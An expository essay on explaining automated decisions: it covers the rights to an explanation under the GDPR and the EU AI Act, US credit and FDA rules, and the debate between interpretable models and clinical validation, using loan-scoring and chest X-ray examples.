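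The loan applicant's three letters show why these requirements matter. The full formula probably fails because most people could not follow it. The counterfactual about her unpaid bills is concise and true, but mentions only one of the six facts that the bank used. A safer letter would list all six and show how far each would have had to change on its own:

| Data used | Her value | Value at which the bank would have approved |
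|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | 2 | 1 |
| Time at address | 1 year | 4 years 8 months |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €4,600 |
| Loan | €10,000 | No amount |
| Time in current job | 3 years | 8 years 6 months |
| Other credit applications | 2 | Not even 0 |

This table is faithful, and an applicant can read it without doing arithmetic. It still needs a warning that the refused application will count against her next time. The judgment doesn't mention stability, so a bank could perhaps omit the warning and still comply.

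SHAP scores, which divide the gap between her score and an average applicant's among the six facts, would help her less. Her recent credit applications get −0.6 and her income −0.2, so she would conclude that the applications mattered more. But a higher income would have got her the loan, while having no recent applications would not. An applicant with an average income, which scores zero, might think that the bank had not used income at all. The bank could prevent this misunderstanding by listing all the data it used and explaining that the scores compare each applicant with an average one. If its model were more complex, the bank would still have to run it on changed data to find out what would have changed the decision.

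A lender that sends an applicant only the top three SHAP scores is in a weaker position, because the applicant doesn't learn about the other data. If the model is a deep network and the scores are approximate, the lender also needs evidence that the scores reflect "the procedure and principles actually applied".

A saliency map alone would probably not satisfy the law. Suppose a hospital let the pneumonia model send patients home without a doctor reading the X-ray. A saliency map would not show a patient what the model detected, whether it also used her age or her notes, or what would have led to a different result. If the map came from a method that barely responds to the network's weights, it would not even describe the procedure the model applied. The hospital would have to add a sentence such as "the software found no opacity in either lung, and an opacity of this size would have led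 to an appointment with a doctor", and test that the sentence is true of the model.

When a doctor reads the film and decides, the decision is not solely automated, so the patient usually has no right to this information under the GDPR. A patient could argue otherwise from the SCHUFA ruling if the doctor nearly always follows the software, but that ruling concerned credit scores.

### Trade secrets

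A competitor could learn a lot from the six-row table. Her monthly income would have had to be €2,200 higher, or her time at the address 3 years and 8 months longer, to close the same gap. One year at an address therefore counts as much as €600 of monthly income in this bank's formula. With a few such letters, a competitor could work out most of the formula.

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about their data when disclosing it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted. According to the GDPR's introductory text,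 protecting a secret should not mean withholding all information from the person.

This procedure also makes some verification possible. CK can't tell whether a short explanation matches the calculation, but an authority that has the formula and her data can recalculate the score. For a deep network, the authority would also need access to the model, to change her data and see whether the output changes as the company claims. Under the GDPR, authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. But under this procedure, the company hands over its secrets only if it claims they are protected, so a false explanation that contains no secrets might never reach anyone who could check it.

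### What the AI Act requires for professionals

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems much as other laws regulate products. Most of its rules about explanations concern the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For chest X-ray software, the provider would be the manufacturer and the deployer would be the hospital.

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known circumstances that could lead to risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. They must also cover the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore doesn't require a heat map, and a provider could comply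 by giving deployers good information about how the system performs and when it fails.

The provider's instructions would often be more useful if they stated where the provider had set the threshold and how to check it on local films. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, a network with a threshold set at one hospital detected almost none of the edema at another. A hospital could use such instructions to prevent failures like this.

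Article 14 requires a system's design to let the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to reading the output, but explanations can make the other requirements harder to meet. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, doctors were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when given written reasons than when given heat maps. A provider that adds fluent explanations to help overseers interpret the output should therefore test whether they still reject it when it is wrong.

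### Who can ask for an explanation under the AI Act?

Article 86 of the Act gives patients and loan applicants, who are neither providers nor deployers, their own right to an explanation. The current text is on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

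Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, except safety components of critical infrastructure. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) go through the list in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the Austrian social affairs ministry's website. The list includes credit scoring, except for fraud detection, as well as risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. In healthcare, it includes software that assesses whether people are entitled to public health services and software that prioritises patients in emergency care.

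Software that looks for pneumonia on an X-ray is high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale, not because it is on the list. Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. A patient could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86 when software moves her down the queue in an emergency department, but not when other software misses an opacity on her X-ray and the doctor relies on it. In the second case, the doctor's ordinary duty to inform patients still applies.

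For decisions on its list, Article 86 applies more widely than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even when a human makes the decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right by extending the GDPR to many scores that someone else acts on. They argue that Article 86 must still add something, and read it as covering any use of a system that could materially influence the outcome. The introductory text is somewhat narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already gives a person the same right.

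The two rights can also apply to different companies. CK's GDPR claim was against Dun & Bradstreet, which calculated her score. Under Article 86, a customer like her would ask the phone operator, which used the score to refuse her. The operator could explain its threshold and any other reasons for the refusal, which the credit agency may not know, but the operator might know little about how the agency calculates the score.

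Providers can weaken the right by classifying a system as not high-risk. The Act allows this for some systems on the list if, among other things, they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 does not cover systems that providers have properly exempted this way. But they argue that a deployer of a high-risk system should not escape the duty by claiming that it used the system only for a minor task. Otherwise, it could defeat the right simply by making that claim.

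### When do these rules apply?

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By the count of the law firm Cooley, the delay is 16 months for systems listed in Annex III and 12 months for systems that are high-risk as products:

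| System | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Yes, but the starting date is unclear |
| Prioritising emergency patients | 2 December 2027 | Yes, but the starting date is unclear |
| Chest X-ray software that is high-risk only as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |

Two other changes could weaken the effect of Articles 13 and 14 on medical devices. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection. Articles 13 and 14 are among those it may limit. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is also exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that sold one unit before August 2028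 can keep selling the same design to other hospitals.

The starting date of Article 86 is harder to determine. The amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems, set the requirements for them, and list the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Article 113 does not name it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable and describes the postponement as covering those three sections. Neither it nor Cooley's overview discusses Article 86.

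On one reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has existed since 2 August 2026. The legislators postponed specific sections, citing standards and compliance costs, but did not postpone Article 86. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant what role a score played in its decision, and Annex III already describes the systems that Article 86 covers.

The other reading is that nobody can use the right yet. Article 86 refers to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes a listed system high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The exemption for existing systems supports this reading. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Taken literally, this exempts a bank that uses a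 credit-scoring system launched in 2025 from Article 86 even after December 2027, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

The wording slightly favours the second reading, because Article 111 refers to the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. But the legislators justified the exemption on the grounds that manufacturers selling further units of the same design should not have to certify them again. That does not justify denying an explanation to someone a bank turns down in 2028. A court or the Commission will have to decide.

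Even if the first reading is correct, the postponement makes the right to an explanation harder to use. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system, but this duty is among the postponed rules. Until December 2027, an applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation but no way of learning that such a system was used. The GDPR right does not depend on these dates, so applicants refused by a solely automated decision can use it now.

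### Reasons and reviewable recommendations in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Under the regulation, "you did not reach the required score" is not a sufficient reason. According to its official commentary, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

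The commentary also describes ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants and pick the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The bank used this method to produce its "top three factors" letter, so the letter would probably be acceptable in the United States.

The other method in the commentary compares her with applicants who only just passed, which is closer to what she wants to know. Lenders may use either method, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully give her different reasons. SHAP scores work easily with both methods, since the lender can choose either group as the reference. But a lender using a complex model still has to show that the factors it names are the ones that lowered her score.

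In American medical law, whether software explains its recommendations helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports health professionals' decisions does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so software that analyses chest X-rays counts as a device however well it explains its output.

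A program that applies a published guideline to a patient's lab results and shows both easily meets the condition about independent review. A deep network with a post hoc explanation may not. It might recommend a drug and list three facts from the patient's notes as the basis. The doctor can check these facts and judge whether they justify the drug. But if the list is plausible but unfaithful, she has reviewed a basis that the software did not use, and the developer would have avoided regulation with an explanation that doesn't do what the condition assumes. The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026, but the condition is part of the statute, and only Congress can change it.

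In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles on transparency for machine-learning software that counts as a medical device. The principles recommend that manufacturers tell users about the device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic when that information is available. Like Article 13 of the AI Act, they allow for a device that cannot explain individual outputs, provided that users know how well it works and for whom.

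### Understanding a decision and contesting it

A person can receive a lawful explanation and still be unable to contest the decision. For example, the applicant can learn from the counterfactual about unpaid bills how to satisfy the bank's rule, but to contest the refusal she needs grounds for thinking that the bank got the facts wrong or shouldn't have such a rule.

Wendehorst and Dorffner take credit assessment as their example of what can make such a decision unlawful. They examine consumer credit law, equality law, data protection law and the AI Act's own list of banned practices. An explanation helps with some of these grounds more than with others:

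- If one of the two bills belongs to someone else, a letter with her data in it is enough for her to notice the mistake.
- If the bank used something that the law forbids, she can find out only from a complete list of the data it used. A bank that chooses its own counterfactual can leave out the revealing one, as in Martens and colleagues' example of the applicant who would have got the loan if she were a man.
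- If the weight on time at the address puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage, she can see that the bank uses the address, but she can't show the effect on the group. For that, she would need figures about other applicants, and no explanation of a single decision contains them.

The Vienna court seems to have had this problem in mind when it asked whether information is meaningful only if it lets people challenge a decision in a "real, profound and promising way". The Court of Justice agreed that the purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision effectively, but its standard concerns the explanation's content and form. A company can check a letter against this standard without knowing whether anyone has ever used such a letter to contest a decision successfully.

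There are good replies to this criticism. Explanation is only one of several rights. A person can also have wrong data corrected, ask for a human to intervene, or complain to an authority with the power to obtain the figures she lacks. A short letter may be enough to show her that a complaint is worthwhile. An explanation that had to include all the evidence for a discrimination claim would be as unreadable as the formula the Court rejected.

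These replies depend on how well the other rights work. CK's case concerned a €10 phone contract, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the EU judgment, which sent the case back to Vienna. Most people would give up much sooner. The human who intervenes also has to be able to overrule the machine. Wendehorst and Dorffner cite European guidance under which human intervention counts only if the person has both the training and the authority to depart from the automated result. A bank employee who sees the same list of three factors as the applicant has little basis for overruling the machine.

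A lender or regulator could test whether explanations help people contest decisions. It could put a wrong fact in some invented loan files and an unlawful factor in others, and leave the rest correct. Each volunteer would receive one kind of explanation letter and decide whether to challenge the refusal, and on what grounds. Trained staff would then rule on the challenges. For each kind of letter, the test would measure the share of wrong refusals that volunteers got reversed and the share of correct refusals that they challenged unsuccessfully.

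## Are interpretable models or clinical validation better safeguards?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, like the bank's loan formula, instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. Many people who write about medicine disagree. They also distrust post hoc explanations, but they want hospitals to test how well a model performs and worry less about how it works.

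### The case for interpretable models

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the second model agreed with the first on every input, nobody would need the first, so the second must be wrong on some inputs. If it agrees with the first for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and someone looking at a single case can't tell whether it is one of them.

An imitation can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the program's scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS never uses it.

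The argument works best against explanations that try to cover a whole model. The statement "With one unpaid bill instead of two, we would have approved the loan" is incomplete, but it is exactly true of the bank's formula. The weakness of such statements is that someone else chooses which ones to make, while a person who has the formula can work out any of them.

Rudin's other premise is that interpretable models usually cost little or no accuracy. Her best-known example comes from a program called CORELS, which looks for the short list of rules that minimises

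(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for these people and no arrest for anyone else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
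- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The three-rule list has similar error rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of these entries, only about 27% of the forms (0.99^130) are free of errors. A defendant can check the three rules himself and object that one of them counts his sex against him. But matching COMPAS doesn't prove that either model is accurate enough to help decide who goes to jail.

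Rudin expects such models to exist in many fields because many models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. But the reason a person is refused a loan can then depend on which model the bank uses, as with the three equally accurate loan formulas. Rudin accepts that a small change in the data can produce a completely different model, and sees this as a chance for experts to pick the one they find clearest.

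She suggests a law against using a black box for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. They would still have to try building one, and regulators could see how much accuracy the black box adds.

### A readable rule about asthma

The best evidence for inspecting a model before using it comes from a mid-1990s study that compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics. According to Caruana (2017), who worked on the study, neural networks were the most accurate, but the team judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simple weighted formula.

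Another of the methods produced a rule that alarmed the researchers: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because people with asthma went to the doctor sooner, and hospitals considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

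Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger. Doctors there treated those patients in the same way, so the rule would have appeared accurate.

The readable rules still missed part of the problem. In Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, the team returned to pneumonia with a newer kind of interpretable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

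z = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which describes this work, reports that the curves also showed lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. The researchers believe the old neural network had also learned this pattern but the rule-based system had not. Reading an interpretable model shows only the patterns that model learned, and a black box may have learned more from the same data.

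Defenders of black boxes can reply that the asthma pattern was not an error. Caruana (2022) agrees that the original model is correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to know who will die under the usual treatment, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The fault therefore lay in the intended use, though the team noticed it by reading a rule. An additive model also makes the repair easy, because a developer can change the asthma term by hand, but choosing the right value is harder. If hospitals gave nearly every patient with asthma extra care, nobody can tell from their records how many would have died without it.

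### Concept bottlenecks and how they leak

An X-ray has no named features such as asthma, only pixels. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, add the names. One network, g, looks at the film x and scores concepts that specialists have chosen, such as an opacity or fluid around the lung. A second part, f, often a simple formula, predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone:

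c = g(x), p = f(c)

Developers often train both parts together, on films that specialists have labelled for each concept:

total penalty = (penalty for the diagnosis) + λ × (penalty for the concepts)

A radiologist can read the concept scores, correct one that is wrong, and see the diagnosis change. This works only if each score carries information about its own concept and nothing else. Suppose the invented pneumonia network becomes a bottleneck model with a single concept, and its formula is z = 10 × (opacity score) − 8. Two films show equally clear opacities, but only one has the hospital marker:

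| | Film with marker | Film without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity score | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Display for the radiologist | Opacity present | Opacity present |
| Probability of pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Probability after the radiologist confirms the opacity (score of 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The network has encoded the marker in the decimals of the opacity score, which researchers call leakage. Training favors leakage when the marker helps to predict the label and λ is small, because the better diagnosis outweighs the slightly worse concept score. The last row shows one way to notice it. Although the radiologist only confirmed the reading already displayed, the probability for the film without the marker more than doubled.

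Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would close this leak, but would also discard the difference between a faint opacity and an obvious one. The developer can instead train the formula on the specialists' own yes-or-no labels, so that it never learns to use the decimals. Accuracy may then fall, especially if the specialists left out a concept that matters. Neither remedy stops the first network from using the marker to decide that an opacity is present. To detect that, the developer has to edit the marker and check whether the opacity score changes.

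Rudin favours another design for images, the prototype network. It compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. The network uses this sum to reach its answer, so the explanation is not post hoc. But a deep network still calculates the similarities, and the explanation doesn't show whether two parts count as alike because of their shape or their contrast.

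### An explainer inside a multi-modal model

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) builds the explanation into a model that combines several kinds of medical data. For each kind, a selection network scores the parts of the input and keeps a fixed number, and the prediction is supposed to use only those. To predict how severe a case of COVID-19 will become, for example, SMILE keeps 30 of the 100 patches in a picture assembled from a CT scan and 20 of 81 clinical features. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises the amount of information kept.

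Yang and colleagues compared these selections with LIME and SHAP explanations of a similar model that has no built-in selection. They ran a sufficiency test on the image regions that each explanation marked, recording the fall in the probability of the predicted class, and also measured maximum sensitivity. Lower is better for both:

| | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 scans, fall in probability | 36.4% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
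| Glaucoma images, fall in probability | 12.0% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| COVID-19 scans, maximum sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Glaucoma images, maximum sensitivity | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

SMILE has the best figure in every row, but 30.2% is surprisingly high, because if the prediction uses only the selected patches, blanking the others should not change it. Training replaces the yes-or-no selection with weights between 0 and 1, so the other patches may still have some influence. The selection network may also choose different patches once the rest of the image is blank.

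The comparison is also biased towards SMILE, which was trained to make predictions from incomplete images. The model that LIME and SHAP explained was not, so part of its larger drop may come from the unfamiliar blank regions, as in the deletion tests. Low sensitivity could simply mean that the network selects much the same patches for everyone.

These metrics can't detect the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg described with their film review. The selection network receives the whole image, so it could recognise a hospital marker and pass on an opacity only when the marker is there. When Yang and colleagues replaced the learned selections with random ones for both modalities, accuracy on COVID-19 fell from 92.4% to 80.3%. The selections clearly affect accuracy, but the drop doesn't show whether they pass on better evidence or already signal the answer.

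The explanations also don't show how much each modality contributed to the prediction. The number of selected parts is fixed in advance, so a patient's explanation always contains 30 patches, even if the prediction depended almost entirely on the clinical features. Yang and colleagues tested fidelity and sensitivity only for images, and they left interactions between modalities to future work.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

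On tabular data, interpretable models often lose little accuracy if developers choose the right kind. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than neural networks or large collections of trees. But additive models appear to match neural networks on healthcare problems, according to AAAS. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable models and black boxes in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Interpreting the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. Much of this evidence comes from people who build interpretable models, so independent comparisons on a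 lender's own data would be more convincing.

There is less evidence for images. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. Yang and colleagues added SMILE's selection to two existing networks for grading glaucoma, and agreement with the correct grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 65.4% to 69.2% for one and from 70.1% to 72.4% for the other. The glaucoma dataset has only 100 patients. On brain scans for depression, SMILE had the highest accuracy at 67.4%, but it ranked patients by risk less well than two of the four methods it was compared with. None of these models can be read like the loan formula, because they still rely mostly on deep networks.

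*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found no significant difference in how accurately models outlined tumours between studies with and without explanations, with average overlap scores of 0.916 and 0.891. This comparison can't show whether interpretable models are less accurate, because most of the explanations were Grad-CAM maps, which are computed after training and so can't make the model less accurate.

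### The case for testing performance

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) disputes an argument by the philosopher Alex John London (2019) that doctors have long relied on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London argued that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why. If an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, more patients may get a wrong diagnosis, so he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

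Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because a theory about how the disease spreads seemed to require it. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanation methods may help people study a model's general behaviour, but that a doctor treating one patient often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read explanations as causal, and may then dismiss a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know. It recommends basing trust on validation and on studies of how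 a model affects decisions.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem with explanations for single patients mostly concerns images. A highlighted kidney doesn't show what the network recognised there, but "glucose" in a patient's record has a clear meaning that a doctor can compare with the case. They also note that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how the machines can fail. Most convincingly, they argue that medicine can use both explanations and validation. Every model needs thorough testing, and explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before they pay for a trial.

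Hatherley and colleagues question the step from an accurate model to healthier patients, because doctors decide what to do with the output. The formula from the earlier discussion of over-reliance shows when they would be right. Suppose a doctor follows 85% of correct outputs from either of two models:

| | Black box | Interpretable model, same reliance | Interpretable model, better reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
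| Model's accuracy | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| Doctor rejects a wrong output | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Doctor's accuracy | 80.5% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

The less accurate model helps patients more only if doctors catch enough additional errors. This is possible, but the experiments with post hoc explanations give little reason to assume it, and a readable model could also be persuasive when it is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also argue that doctors may refuse to use black boxes at all. That argument depends on what doctors actually do, which may differ between hospitals.

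### What testing can detect

External validation, or testing a model on data from places that did not supply its training data, can reveal failures without explaining them. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks performed poorly on Spanish X-rays, which would have been reason enough not to use them. But many developers never run such a test. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a review of multi-modal systems, found that only a few studies used data from several outside institutions.

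Validation can also check calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the patients given an 80% probability of disease have it. Checking this at a new hospital lets doctors judge how far to trust the model's probabilities there. Chapagai and colleagues found that a model's confidence was generally a better guide to its errors than heat maps.

However, calibration is measured across groups of patients. Suppose a model gives 200 patients an 80% probability of pneumonia, and half of them have films with the hospital marker. If 95 of the 100 patients with the marker have pneumonia and 65 of the 100 without it do, the model is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but its estimate is too low for patients with the marker and too high for the rest. Splitting the patients by marker would reveal this, but somebody would have to suspect the marker first.

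Monitoring can detect problems that appear after a hospital starts using a model. Some show up quickly. A hospital that normally sees many patients with edema should notice within days if its software almost never reports any. Smaller changes take much longer. If a model detects 90% of cases, the margin of error after n confirmed cases is roughly

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n)

The margin of error is about 6 percentage points after 100 cases and 2 points after 1,000, so a hospital that sees 100 cases of a disease each year could take years to notice a drop from 90% to 87%. The confirmed cases may also be unrepresentative, because patients the software clears often get no further tests.

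Lenders have a worse version of this problem. A bank can see which approved applicants repay their loans, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its accuracy figures therefore come mostly from people unlike those it refuses. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects and see how many repay. This would cost some money, but it would measure how often the model rejects people who would have repaid, which is the error the bank is otherwise most likely to miss.

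Even that would give the refused applicant only an average. If one of the unpaid bills belongs to someone else, a validation study won't reveal the mistake in her file, whereas a readable formula shows her that the bills counted and by how much. HealthExec reports that Babic and colleagues, who think enthusiasm for explainable AI in healthcare is overstated, make an exception for this kind of concern. They would use an interpretable model from the start where people need clear reasons and procedures set in advance, and would accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of procedural fairness. That loss could also harm other applicants, because a less accurate model may refuse more people who would have repaid.
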